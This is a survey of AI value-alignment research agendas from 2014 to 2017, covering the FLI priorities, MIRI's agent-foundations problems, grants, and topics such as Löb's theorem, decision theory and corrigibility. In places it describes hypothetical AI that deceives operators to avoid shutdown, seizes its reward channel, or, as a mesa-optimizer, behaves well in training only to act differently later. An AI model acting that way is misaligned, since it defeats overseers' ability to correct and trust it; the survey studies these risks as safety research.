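# Technical research agendas on AI value alignment, 2014 to 2017: agent foundations and machine-learning safety

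## Background: AI safety research in 2015 and the first shared list of priorities

Value alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its operators, or people in general, want. Between late 2014 and 2017, several groups published research agendas on it, which listed open technical problems and gave reasons for working on those problems first. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small non-profit in Berkeley, California, called for a mathematical theory of how an ideal agent inside the world should reason and decide, and later named this work agent foundations. Researchers at Google Brain, OpenAI, DeepMind, Stanford and Berkeley called for experiments on the learning systems of the time, an approach known as machine-learning safety. The two camps later argued over which approach deserved money and people. In January 2015, before this argument was fully under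 way, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a Boston non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published a document that covered both kinds of problem, and thousands of people signed the accompanying letter.

### Basic terms

The agendas share a vocabulary that comes mostly from AI textbooks. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) uses "agent" to mean a system that perceives and acts in some environment. A robot vacuum cleaner, for example, is an agent whose environment consists of the floor, the furniture and the dirt. Its policy is the rule for choosing its next action, such as turning left or switching on the brush, based on what it has sensed so far.

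In reinforcement learning, the designer assigns a number, called the reward, to the outcome of each action, and a training algorithm adjusts the policy by trial and error to increase total reward. Supervised learning uses examples labeled with the right answers. A person might label ten thousand photographs "dirt" or "carpet pattern", and the algorithm fits a function that reproduces those labels and, ideally, labels new photographs correctly.

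A utility function is a rule that scores outcomes. If U(s) is the score of outcome s and P(s | a) is the probability of s after action a, an ideal agent picks the action with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of P(s | a) × U(s) over all outcomes. Reward, which is easily confused with utility, is a signal that reaches the machine, and a capable enough machine might tamper with it. Utility depends on the outcome itself, whether or not any sensor registers it. Many of the problems on the agendas arise because reward and utility differ, or because either of them differs from what the owner of the vacuum cleaner had in mind.

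### AI in 2015 and the groups involved

In February 2015 DeepMind, a London company that Google had bought the year before, published a reinforcement-learning program that learned to play 49 Atari games from the screen pixels and the score. It matched or beat a professional games tester on many of them, though it had to be trained separately for each game. In March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one, but it could only play Go. Russell and colleagues list other successes of the period in what they call component tasks, including speech recognition, image classification and machine translation, but nobody had a general system.

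So the researchers behind every agenda had to guess what kind of system they were preparing for. Muehlhauser (2015), in *MIRI's New Technical Research Agenda*, concluded that without designs to test, the research had to be theoretical and exploratory. Owen Cotton-Barratt of the Centre for Effective Altruism in Oxford went further. In a summary that appears in the Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched*, he said he did not expect superintelligent systems to share the architectures of the day at all. Researchers who favored experiments guessed instead that at least some of what people learned from current systems would carry over to later ones.

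MIRI, the oldest of the groups, began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. The Future of Humanity Institute opened at Oxford in 2005 under the philosopher Nick Bostrom and closed in April 2024. FLI began in March 2014, and its founders include the physicist Max Tegmark and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. OpenAI started in December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory in San Francisco, with Elon Musk among its backers. In 2016 Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, set up the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. Much of the money came from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that grew out of the charity evaluator GiveWell and made AI risk a priority in March 2015.

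### Two earlier works

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the subject to general readers. He argued that a highly intelligent machine would not necessarily have human values, and that a machine with almost any final goal would have reasons to keep itself running, protect the goal from change and gather resources. If so, people might get only one chance to set the goal correctly. Russell and colleagues draw on the book for several of their long-term problems, including agents that seize control of their own reward signal.

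The other work is twenty years older, and writers from both later camps cite it. Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics*, took Isaac Asimov's fictional rule that a robot may not injure a human being and tried to turn part of it into a planning algorithm. They start from two examples of agents that follow their instructions but cause harm. A construction robot told to fill a pothole does so but leaves a steamroller, lumps of tar and an oil slick on a busy highway. A software agent told to bring disk use below 90% deletes irreplaceable files that nobody had backed up.

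A utility function could in principle rule such plans out, but Weld and Etzioni thought it would take too much computation, because the planner would have to find the best plan instead of any adequate one, and in the worst case examine them all. They proposed two constraints that require less computation. A plan satisfies *dont-disturb(C)* if every instance of the condition C that holds at the start still holds after each of the agent's actions. This constraint takes priority over the agent's goal. The weaker *restore(C)* applies only to the final state, and it gives way when the goal itself requires C to be false.

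Before the planner adds an action, it checks each of the action's effects against each constraint. If a constraint protects any file without a tape copy, a planner considering a command to delete such a file can add a step that archives it first, or look for another way to free disk space. The check is fast, but it depends on assumptions that Weld and Etzioni state openly: the agent knows the initial state completely and correctly, nothing else changes the world, and every action has a predictable effect. Someone also has to specify in advance what the agent must leave alone. None of these assumptions holds for a robot in a real kitchen or on a real road, which is why the same difficulty reappeared on the agendas two decades later.

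### The open letter and the research priorities

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) brought 79 people to Puerto Rico for three days at the start of January 2015. Russell, Tegmark and Daniel Dewey of the Future of Humanity Institute drew up a list of research priorities with input from the participants, and FLI published an open letter supporting it. FLI's *2015 Annual Report* (2016) reports 8,600 signatures. *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015) lists DeepMind's founders and research leaders from Facebook, IBM and Microsoft among the signatories. Oren Etzioni also signed, although he thought press coverage of the risks was maligning his field. The letter endorsed research on AI systems that do what people want them to do, which few AI researchers could object to, and signing it did not commit anyone to a view on superintelligence.

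Much of the priorities document covers non-technical topics: job forecasts, liability for driverless cars, autonomous weapons and privacy. Russell and colleagues sort the computer science research by how a system can fail.

Verification ("Did I build the system right?") comes first, and means proving that a system meets its formal specification. The model case is seL4, an operating-system kernel whose developers checked it mathematically against such a specification, which gave a strong guarantee against crashes and unsafe operations. AI systems are harder to verify. Programmers of ordinary software know the machine it will run on, whereas a robot's designer knows its surroundings only in part. For systems that learn, theory offers guarantees of the form "with probability at least 1 − δ, the error is at most ε", but these mostly hold for simple, unrealistic settings, and even there they require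 far more data than anyone is likely to have.

Validity is the question "Did I build the right system?", and it matters because a verified system can still do harm. A verification theorem has the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the behaviour satisfies requirements ψ", but φ may be false in the real world, or ψ may be the wrong requirements. Russell and colleagues give an example from Russell's textbook, in which a robot vacuum cleaner must clean up as much dirt as possible and is able to empty its dirt container. It will repeatedly empty the container onto the floor and clean up the same dirt. The designer should have asked for a clean floor. Designers cannot find this mistake by proof, because nobody has a formal definition of "desirable" against which to check ψ.

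Security is about how to stop outsiders from deliberately manipulating a system. The example is Heartbleed, a then-recent bug in widely used encryption software. Verified hardware and software could make such bugs much rarer. Control is about what to do after something has gone wrong: "OK, I built the system wrong; can I fix it?" The example is an automated car, which needs a reliable way to return control to a human driver.

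The document then repeats all four headings for systems that would learn as broadly as humans and outperform them at most cognitive tasks, and this part includes MIRI's problems. Long-term verification covers systems that rewrite themselves, possibly many times. Ideally, such a system would prove that its successor reasons soundly, but Gödel's incompleteness theorem blocks the obvious method, because a consistent and sufficiently strong formal system cannot prove its own consistency. Long-term validity covers decision theory, agents that are part of the environment they reason about, and logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what follows from known facts when there is too little time to compute it. It also includes experimental questions, such as how a learned concept will generalise in a radically new context. Control covers corrigible agents, which accept correction and shutdown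 without trying to cause or prevent them, and a proposal for experiments on simple systems that acquire resources as a subgoal. The bibliography lists at least six MIRI technical reports from 2014, along with papers on control theory and verified robots.

This was a real but limited concession to MIRI, whose work had little standing in academic AI. Russell and colleagues recall that Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" less than a day before Leo Szilard conceived of the chain reaction. They compare long-term research to home insurance, where a modest outlay makes sense as long as the probability of a fire is not negligible. That argument supports some spending, but it doesn't help decide how to divide the money between a theorem about self-trust and an experiment on a cleaning robot, and the document does not rank the two. Support for long-term research also did not depend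 on agreement about an "intelligence explosion", the rapid self-improvement of a machine. The document quotes an expert panel of 2008–09 that was sceptical of the idea but still wanted more research.

### The 2015 grants

After the conference Musk gave FLI $10 million for research. Nearly 300 applicants asked for about $105 million in total, and on 1 July 2015 FLI announced 37 winners. The Future of Life Institute gives the sum awarded as $7.1 million, though a later page, Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, has $6.5 million for the same 37. Musk's contribution to the round had a ceiling of $6 million. According to Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), good proposals would have missed out at that level, so Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000. A selection of the awards shows the range:

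| Recipient | Project | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Nick Bostrom, Oxford | Strategic Research Center for Artificial Intelligence | $1,500,000 |
| Stuart Russell, Berkeley | Value Alignment and Moral Metareasoning | $342,727 |
| Percy Liang, Stanford | Predictable AI via Failure Detection and Robustness | $255,160 |
| Benja Fallenstein, MIRI | Aligning Superintelligence With Human Interests | $250,000 |
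| Daniel Weld, Washington | Computational Ethics for Probabilistic Planning | $200,000 |
| Bas Steunebrink, IDSIA (Switzerland) | Experience-based AI | $196,650 |
| Paul Christiano, Berkeley | Counterfactual Human Oversight | $50,000 |

Some of these projects take conflicting approaches. In the summaries that the Future of Life Institute published, MIRI's team promises toy models and formal foundations, and compares itself to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who derived the rocket equation in 1903, long before spaceflight. The Swiss team thinks formal proof is a poor tool for the same job because proofs rest on idealised assumptions about the world. It would let a system make small, reversible changes to itself and keep those that experience supports. Christiano's project takes a third approach, in which a system should do what its human operator would have done if asked.

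Open Philanthropy reported that deep learning was somewhat under-represented among the round's winners, and suspected that small budgets were part of the reason. Finalists had heard that requests below $100,000 stood a better chance, and some strong proposals from leading institutions dropped out. One of the reviewers was Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, the best-known agenda of the experimental camp, appeared a year later with Amodei as first author.

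In a review a year and a half later, Open Philanthropy cited FLI's count of 43 peer-reviewed papers and 87 workshops that grantees had organised or attended, which are measures of activity. More importantly for this report, it also worried that some applicants might relabel their existing work as safety research without changing it. Many of the three-year projects also ran on about $60,000 a year, less than the cost of one graduate student. Larger sums soon followed. Open Philanthropy recommended $5,555,550 over five years for Russell's centre at Berkeley alone, nearly as much as FLI had spread over 37 teams.

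### Mallah's survey and the list of agendas

By the end of 2016 there were enough research agendas to warrant an overview. Richard Mallah, a Future of Life Institute (FLI) volunteer who had contributed to the first draft of the priorities, prepared one for a conference at Asilomar, California, in January 2017. FLI's *The Landscape of AI Safety and Beneficence Research* (2017) merges four documents: FLI's priorities, both of MIRI's agendas and the paper by Amodei and colleagues. Mallah keeps FLI's four headings and adds a fifth, "foundations", before them for topics such as logical uncertainty and decision theory.

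The lists overlap more than their differences in style suggest. Amodei and colleagues had written about distributional shift, a difference between the data a system was trained on and the data it receives in use. Mallah put this under inductive ambiguity identification, a MIRI problem that is roughly the task of detecting when the training data leave the right answer open. He considered most of the techniques exploratory and favoured a portfolio of approaches. That was sensible for a funder with many applicants, but it gave researchers no order of priority for choosing what to work on next.

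The agendas appeared in this order:

- December 2014: MIRI's *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, which MIRI renamed in 2016 as its agent foundations agenda.
- January 2015: FLI's research priorities, by Russell, Dewey and Tegmark.
- June 2016: *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Amodei and colleagues.
- July 2016: MIRI's second agenda, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*.
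- January 2017: Mallah's survey.

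## MIRI's agent foundations agenda of 2014

MIRI published the first of these agendas, *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), in December 2014. It described six research topics that Soares and Fallenstein thought people could work on before anyone knew how to build a machine smarter than a human, and MIRI produced a longer supporting paper for each. In July 2016 MIRI retitled the document to distinguish it from a second agenda, on machine learning, that it was planning, as it explained in an update to *Our new technical research agenda overview*. The revised text appeared in a Springer anthology in 2017 as *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*. It kept the same problems but toned down some of the claims.

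### Three challenges and four tests

Soares and Fallenstein begin with the danger that Bostrom had described in *Superintelligence*, a machine that gathers resources whatever its final goal. People are already using those resources, so the machine would have a reason to take them, and a reason to deceive anyone who might switch it off. To avoid building such an agent, designers have to meet three challenges:

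- Reliable agents: build an agent that reliably pursues whatever goals its designers give it.
- Error tolerance: make sure that the agent helps its programmers to correct its design, since the early versions will contain mistakes.
- Value specification: state beneficial goals formally, or find a way for the agent to learn them.

Soares and Fallenstein call a smarter-than-human system "aligned" if it reliably pursues beneficial goals. Most of the agenda is about reliability. Four of the six topics (realistic world-models, decision theory, logical uncertainty and Vingean reflection) come under the first challenge, because that challenge offered the most questions researchers could start on immediately. Soares and Fallenstein say much less about what "beneficial" means. A footnote in the revised text adds that the interests of animals and sentient machines should count too.

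A problem had to pass four tests to get on the list. It had to be tractable, meaning concrete enough for immediate progress. It had to be uncrowded, which ruled out program verification. Soares and Fallenstein thought that problem crucial, but many people were already studying it. It had to be focused, so that solving it would help align systems and not just build more capable ones. And it had to be work that people could not safely hand over to machines.

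The delegation test is based on the expectation that early AI systems will do much of the research on later ones. Computer vision is safe to delegate because agents with almost any goals benefit from seeing better. But it is unsafe to delegate error tolerance, because a machine with a reason to manipulate its programmers should not design the means by which they correct it. People also need to know what they are delegating. They could ask a capable system for better approximations to Bayesian inference, the standard rule for revising probabilities from evidence, because the rule defines what the system should approximate. Before anyone had worked out probability theory, a request for "good ways to revise beliefs" would have been too vague to be safe.

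These tests favour neglected problems that a mathematician can start on right away. None of them measures how likely a problem is to cause an accident in a real system, which an engineer would want to know first.

### The case for theory first

The agenda's main example is an electronic circuit from Bird and Layzell's 2002 paper *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*. The experiment used a genetic algorithm, a program that generates candidate designs, keeps those that score best, varies them and repeats. The algorithm controlled switches that determined how transistors on a circuit board were connected. Its task was to produce an oscillator, a circuit that generates a regular signal. One of the winning circuits generated no signal of its own. It used the tracks of the circuit board as an aerial, picked up signals from nearby computers and amplified them. In their abstract, reproduced in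 FoAM's *adaptive machines*, Bird and Layzell argue that only unconstrained physical systems in real environments can build new sensors in this way. According to Salon's *When machines breed* (2004), even the circuits that stayed within the rules were often impossible to explain.

Soares and Fallenstein use the radio to argue that designers need theory. A search process in the physical world can use anything physically present, including things the designer left out of the model. A test shows only how the system behaves under the test conditions. More intelligent systems will find more strategies that nobody imagined, and their mistakes could be catastrophic. So even extensive testing, plus an intuition that the good behaviour will continue, is not enough. Designers also need a formal understanding of why it should continue, which means knowing precisely what problem the system is supposed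 to solve and precisely why this particular system should solve it. They argue that work on the first question can start now, though the second has to wait until someone has a design.

For the first part, Soares and Fallenstein wanted to do for general intelligence what Claude Shannon had done for chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mere machine could play chess, because each step in arithmetic follows necessarily from the last, while no chess move follows necessarily from the position. In 1950 Shannon described an ideal solution, which was to draw the tree of all possible continuations and work backwards from the final positions to find the best move. No computer can draw the whole tree, but a programmer who understands it knows what a practical shortcut should approximate and can say where the shortcut will go wrong.

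The radio supports only part of this argument. A mathematical proof is also about a simplified model, and a proof about ten transistors would have left out the circuit board tracks just as a simulation would have. The experimenters lacked a better statement of the task, such as "generate a signal without any input from outside". This supports the first half of a formal understanding well, but gives much less support to the hope that proofs will one day cover the second half. The chess analogy is also incomplete, because chess had complete rules and an exact definition of checkmate before Shannon began, and nobody has an equivalent for "a good outcome in the world".

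*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), MIRI's later restatement of these problems, gives a mathematical argument against relying on tests. Suppose a safe program prints only 1s, a single 0 is a disaster, and nobody can understand the code. Among programs of length L that print 1s and then a 0, the longest delay before the 0 is a version of the Busy Beaver function, BB(L), which grows faster than any computable function. To be certain that an arbitrary program of length L is safe, a tester has to watch it print BB(L) ones. Even if all the other programs are easy cases, the average delay across programs is roughly BB(L) divided by an exponential in L, which still outgrows every computable function.

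The result is sound, but it concerns certainty about arbitrary programs that nobody can read. Aircraft engineers don't have that kind of certainty either, and rely on tests, partial understanding and safety margins. How much theory that partial understanding requires for an intelligent agent is an open question.

Soares and Fallenstein report that some readers thought decision theory and logical uncertainty sounded like general AI theory, and wanted more work on constraining AI or teaching it values. They admit that a good theory of either topic might help people build any intelligent system, which makes it harder for these topics to pass the test of focus. They reply that alignment needs the theory more than capability does, because builders can reach superintelligence with heuristics they don't understand but are unlikely to align it that way. In 2014 they wrote that theory would make aligned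 systems "drastically easier" to design. In the revised text this became "markedly easier", and a demand that "the theory come first" became a demand for certain theoretical insights. Neither version gives evidence for the size of the difference, although most of the case for the agenda depends on it.

### World-models

To say how well an agent would do in reality, a theorist needs a set of possible worlds, a probability for each and a way of scoring the result. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff supplied all three for the simpler task of prediction. His agent receives one bit at a time, a 0 or a 1, and predicts the next. The possible worlds are computer programs that produce strings of bits, and a program of length ℓ bits starts with weight 2^−ℓ. A 10-bit program starts with eight times the weight of a 13-bit one. The agent discards any program that predicts a bit wrongly, and the remaining programs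 keep their relative weights.

This method limits how much worse the agent's predictions can be than those of any single hypothesis. Let π(h) be the starting weight of hypothesis h, and h(e) the probability that h assigns to the evidence e. The agent's own probability for e is a weighted sum over all hypotheses, so it is at least π(h) × h(e). Taking logarithms shows that the agent's total loss exceeds that of h by at most −log₂ π(h), which is the length ℓ of the program. If some 100-bit program predicts the world well, the agent's total loss is at most 100 bits more than that program's, however long the agent runs.

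Marcus Hutter extended the scheme to choosing actions in 2000 with a theoretical agent called AIXI. On each turn, AIXI outputs an action and receives an observation and a reward. It considers every program that fits the history so far, weights each by 2^−ℓ, and takes the first action of the plan with the highest expected total reward.

Both constructions put the agent outside its world, connected to it only by incoming bits and outgoing actions. AIXI can't appear in any of the possible worlds it considers, because those worlds are all computable and AIXI is not. Demski and Garrabrant use two characters to explain the difference between an agent outside its world and one inside it. Alexei is playing a video game. He can hold every possible version of the game in his head, and nothing in the game can alter his brain. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that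 world, so she cannot store even one complete description of it, and any such description would have to include her. AIXI is like Alexei, and it cannot represent a hammer falling on the computer that runs it.

Naturalized induction is the problem of finding a counterpart to Solomonoff's theory of induction for an embedded agent like Emmy. Soares and Fallenstein break it into the questions of which possible worlds contain a given algorithm running somewhere inside them, what it means for one of these worlds to be simpler than another, and how a theorist should score the agent. In 2013, Rob Bensinger suggested giving the agent a hypothesis about the physical universe, a separate store of what it knows by introspection, and a "bridging hypothesis" to connect the two. Demski and Garrabrant doubt that this is the right structure, and remark that nobody imagines a baby learning this way.

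Researchers have made more progress on worlds that contain several agents. If each agent tries to predict the others by simulating them, the simulations never finish. In 2015 Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced reflective oracles, hypothetical devices that answer questions about programs, including programs that consult the same oracle. Where an answer would lead to a contradiction, the oracle answers at random, much as a rock-paper-scissors player chooses moves at random to avoid being predicted. With such an oracle, agents can treat one another as ordinary parts of the world. They also need unlimited computing power, so the result doesn't address the problems that an agent like Emmy has because it is smaller than its environment.

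A second problem is how to specify the agent's goal. AIXI maximises a reward that arrives through its input channel, so a very capable version would do best by seizing the channel. Punishing it for attempts would teach it to behave well only until it was strong enough to succeed. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that the goal must be defined in terms of what happens in the world instead of what the agent observes. They take the deliberately simple goal of having as much diamond as possible, where "diamond" means carbon atoms in a particular arrangement. But the agent's world-model is a program that predicts its observations, and nothing in it is labelled "carbon atom". It might be possible to search for atoms if the program simulates them one by one, but a program that simulates quantum physics may contain nothing that corresponds neatly to a single atom. Soares and Fallenstein use the term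 "ontology identification" for finding the things a goal refers to inside a world-model that describes the world in other terms.

The problem gets worse if the agent later learns better physics, since a goal written for the old model may then refer to nothing. Peter de Blanc called this an "ontological crisis" in 2011. People seem to survive such crises easily, and still care about their children after learning that children consist of quarks. Demski and Garrabrant suggest that human values survive because they belong to high-level models of the world, which change little when the underlying physics changes. This explanation is plausible, but it doesn't provide a procedure for finding the diamond, and they still listed both ontological crises and naturalized induction among the unsolved problems.

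### Decision theory

A decision theory should identify an agent's best action. Usually, this means working out what would happen after each possible action and choosing the one with the highest expected utility. Soares and Fallenstein object that "what would happen" has no clear meaning for a deterministic program, because the program will in fact take only one of the actions.

Their example is a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy. Each player chooses to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice, and the payoffs (first player, second player) are:

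| | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **First player cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **First player defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Under causal decision theory, the standard account, the first player holds the other's move fixed, since neither move can physically affect the other. Defecting then yields 3 instead of 2 if the copy cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the copy defects. So the player defects, the copy reasons identically, and each gets 1. But two runs of the same program on the same input cannot give different outputs, so the only possible outcomes are those with payoffs 2, 2 and 1, 1, and the player prefers the first.

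Soares and Fallenstein then consider a copy that makes the same move as the player only 98% of the time. If the other program matches the player's move with probability p, whichever move it is, cooperating yields 2p on average and defecting yields p + 3(1 − p), or 3 − 2p. Cooperating is better whenever p is above 3/4, and at 98% it yields 1.96 against 1.04. Here p is given, but a general theory would have to derive it from the two programs, which might use different programming languages or share only part of their code. The theory would have to determine what other algorithms would do if the player's algorithm gave an output that, as a matter of logic, it does not give. Soares and Fallenstein call this the problem of logical counterfactuals.

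Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) approached the problem through proof in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, studying programs that play the game once after reading each other's source code. Earlier writers had found a program that cooperates with exact copies of itself and defects against everything else. Two copies form a program equilibrium, meaning that neither player gains by submitting a different program. However, *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding one comment to either copy's code is enough to make them defect.

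Barasz and colleagues replaced the comparison of code with proof. Their program, FairBot, cooperates if and only if it can prove in Peano Arithmetic, the standard formal system for arithmetic, that its opponent will cooperate with it. FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, provided that Peano Arithmetic proves no falsehoods. Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic, implies that two FairBots cooperate with each other, although mutual defection also looks consistent. The theorem is that, for any statement P, a system that can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" can also prove P.

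The proof is short. Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates and B the statement that the second does.

1. If A is provable, the second FairBot finds the proof and cooperates, so B is true. In the same way, if B is provable then A is true.
2. So if "A and B" is provable, "A and B" is true.
3. The system can prove step 2 by inspecting the code. By Löb's theorem it can therefore prove "A and B", and both programs cooperate.

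The argument still works if the two FairBots have different code or use somewhat different formal systems. FairBot's weakness is that it also cooperates with a program that cooperates unconditionally, and gets 2 when it could have had 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues fixed this with PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, but defects against an unconditional cooperator and gets 3. The second proof needs a slightly stronger system, one that assumes the consistency of arithmetic, because otherwise PrudentBot could not rule out that FairBot might find a proof of the false claim that the defector cooperates.

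Barasz and colleagues found no useful sense in which one program of this type is best, because an opponent might cooperate only with programs that cooperate with defectors. Such an opponent would cooperate with the gullible program and defect against PrudentBot. Finding the proofs also takes an enormous amount of searching, although the 2016 paper extended the result to agents with limited resources. Since then, researchers have studied the subject mainly as game theory. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) examines how programs from different proposals fare against each other, and an appendix to *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) derives FairBot's cooperation again, still assuming that the formal system proves only truths.

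Löb's theorem can do harm when an agent reasons about its own action, rather than its opponent's as FairBot does. Demski and Garrabrant show this with a choice between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. The agent searches for proofs about what it would get from each, takes the $5 if it finds a proof that this pays more, and otherwise takes the $10. Let P be the statement "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get $0". If P is provable, the agent finds the proof and takes the $5. The first half of P is then true, and so is the second, because the agent doesn't take the $10 and in logic a false condition implies anything. The agent can therefore prove that if P is provable then P is true. By Löb's theorem, P is provable, so the agent takes the $5 given enough time.

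Ordinary probability does no better, because an agent that is certain it won't take the $10 has to divide zero by zero to calculate the expected result of taking it. Having the agent occasionally pick at random makes the calculation possible, but the answer can be wrong. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent applying for a job as a security guard, where the interviewer can read its source code. A rare random theft might go unpunished, but a policy of stealing would lose the agent the job.

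*Embedded Agency* presents updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, as an elegant solution for many such cases. The agent follows the policy it would have committed to before it learned anything. For example, Alice draws a high or low card with equal chances and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. When her card is low, she is tempted to show it and lose nothing. But if she always shows low cards, Bob will know that a hidden card is high, and she will lose a dollar half the time, or 50 cents on average. If she never shows her card, Bob says one half and she loses 25 cents every time. Under updateless decision theory, she therefore keeps even a low card hidden. However, choosing a policy in advance requires the agent to foresee every situation, which an agent smaller than its world can't do. With 10 possible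 observations and 2 actions, there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, policies to compare, and each new observation doubles the number. Logical counterfactuals were also still an open problem in *Embedded Agency*.

### Vingean reflection

Soares and Fallenstein expected that people would build a moderately intelligent system, which would then improve itself or build a successor. The outcome would then depend on how well the first system reasons about the second. It can't check each of the successor's future decisions, because if it could work them all out in advance, the successor would not be any smarter. They name the problem after Vernor Vinge, a science-fiction writer and mathematician who stressed how hard it is to predict minds smarter than one's own. Engineers can verify that a military drone obeys its rules of engagement, but it would be harder to verify an artificial general that has to run a whole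 war.

Since people use formal proof where failure would be very costly, as with autopilots, Soares and Fallenstein start with an agent that does the same. It soon runs into what they call the Löbian obstacle:

1. The parent agent uses a formal system T, and takes an action only if T proves that the action is safe.
2. It considers building a successor that follows the same rule with the same T.
3. Since it can't examine the successor's actions one by one, it needs a general argument: the successor will act only if T proves the action safe, so the action will be safe.
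4. For this the parent must prove in T that "if T proves the action safe, then it is safe", for every action the successor might take.
5. By Löb's theorem, T can prove this about an action only if T already proves that the action is safe. Blanket trust would thus require T to prove every action safe, including the disastrous ones, and its proofs would be worthless.

If trust requires proof, an agent can't fully trust a successor whose reasoning system is as strong as its own. It can trust a successor that uses a weaker system, but then each generation reasons with less than the one before, which conflicts with the aim of self-improvement. Trusting without proof can also fail. Suppose the goal is for someone to press a button eventually. An agent that assumes its later self is reliable can leave the button for tomorrow, and if every later agent does the same, nobody ever presses it. Demski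 and Garrabrant call this the procrastination paradox, and say that any solution has to avoid both failures.

The obvious objection is that no practical agent will run on formal proof, and the Swiss team among the 2015 grant winners wanted systems to rely on experience instead. Soares and Fallenstein accept that real agents will reason with uncertainty, but point to early work in which much the same obstacles reappeared in probabilistic logics. That work shows that adding probabilities doesn't automatically remove the problem, but it leaves open whether an agent that learns from experience would have it in practice, and nobody had such an agent to examine.

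Results so far cover limited cases, such as agents that aim only for a good-enough outcome, and work continues on a small scale. A short informal note, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, relaxes a 2025 paper's assumption that an agent knows exactly which choices its future self will judge best. If the agent's estimate is off by ε, the final result is off by at most ε. According to the note, this does not yet guarantee that the agent will refrain from harmful changes to itself, which would require the error to shrink to zero as the agent learns. A reader commenting on *seeking collaborators*, a later appeal for help with the same research, questions how much effort the Löbian obstacle deserves. The reader thinks it matters for a system that rewrites itself all the way to superintelligence, but would prefer research on systems whose basic learning algorithm stays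 fixed, where useful proofs might be easier to get. The obstacle's urgency therefore depends largely on whether developers will let AI systems redesign their own foundations.

### Value specification

A reliable agent can still have the wrong goal. Soares and Fallenstein imagine a superintelligent system that cures cancer by stealing resources, covering the biosphere with robotic laboratories and kidnapping test subjects. It would not help if the system understood what its makers had meant. People understand that evolution made sex pleasant for the sake of reproduction, and they use contraceptives anyway. So designers must build the agent to adopt their intentions, and because nobody can write those intentions down in full, it will have to learn them. (Error tolerance, the other remaining challenge, is mostly about corrigibility, which has a section of its own below.)

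Any set of labelled examples an agent learns from will leave things out. A training set might label many scenes with happy people "good" and many scenes of suffering "bad". The simplest rule that fits could be that human-shaped things with happy expressions are good, and a system that learned this rule might fill the world with smiling animatronic dolls. Soares and Fallenstein call for a method of ambiguity identification, by which the agent would notice which differences its examples don't cover, construct new cases that differ only in those ways, and ask its operators about them. The agent would also need some sense of which questions are worth asking, such as whether the figures are really human, and which are not, such as whether there was a breeze in the picture. It could hardly judge this without some model of its operators.

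That leads to operator modelling, in which the agent should build a model of its operator and extract the operator's preferences from it. Inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell had proposed in 2000, does this by assuming that the person is maximising some reward and inferring which reward would explain their behaviour. Soares and Fallenstein thought it a good start, but they wanted a model that could become arbitrarily accurate and that treated the operator as a physical part of the world. But a perfectly accurate model of a person would include their habits, slips and contradictions without showing which parts of their behaviour express a preference.

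Demski and Garrabrant compare the machine to an adult who wants to help a toddler get what it wants. The toddler may be too inconsistent to count as wanting anything definite, may have nonsensical ideas about the world, and may seem to want almost anything if the adult phrases the questions cleverly enough. They also stress Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what it stood for once someone optimises it. Height and basketball skill generally go together, but a coach who picks players by height alone will get a team that is worse than its height would suggest. For the same reason, a small error in the learned values would matter more as the agent got better at pursuing them.

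### The same problems as *Embedded Agency*

Demski and Garrabrant first released *Embedded Agency* in 2018, followed it with a formal paper early in 2019, and substantially revised all versions in August 2020, according to MIRI's page for the work. *Embedded Agency* puts the 2014 problems under new headings. It groups logical uncertainty, on which MIRI had by then obtained the agenda's best-known result, with naturalized induction and ontological crises under world-models. It treats Vingean reflection, value learning and corrigibility as forms of "robust delegation", the task of handing a goal to something more capable than oneself. Decision theory keeps its own heading.

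The fourth heading, subsystem alignment, was new. When a designer searches a large space of programs for one that performs well, the program chosen may itself search for ways to reach a goal, and its goal may differ from the designer's. Demski and Garrabrant call such a program a "mesa-optimizer", a term from work by Evan Hubinger and colleagues. Their example from nature is evolution, which selected for reproduction and produced people, who want many other things. A mesa-optimizer that understood its situation might perform well during training only so that the designer would keep it, then behave differently in use. Soares and Fallenstein had worried in 2014 about what a designed agent would do with its goals, but the designer may not have chosen a mesa-optimizer's goals or even know that it exists.

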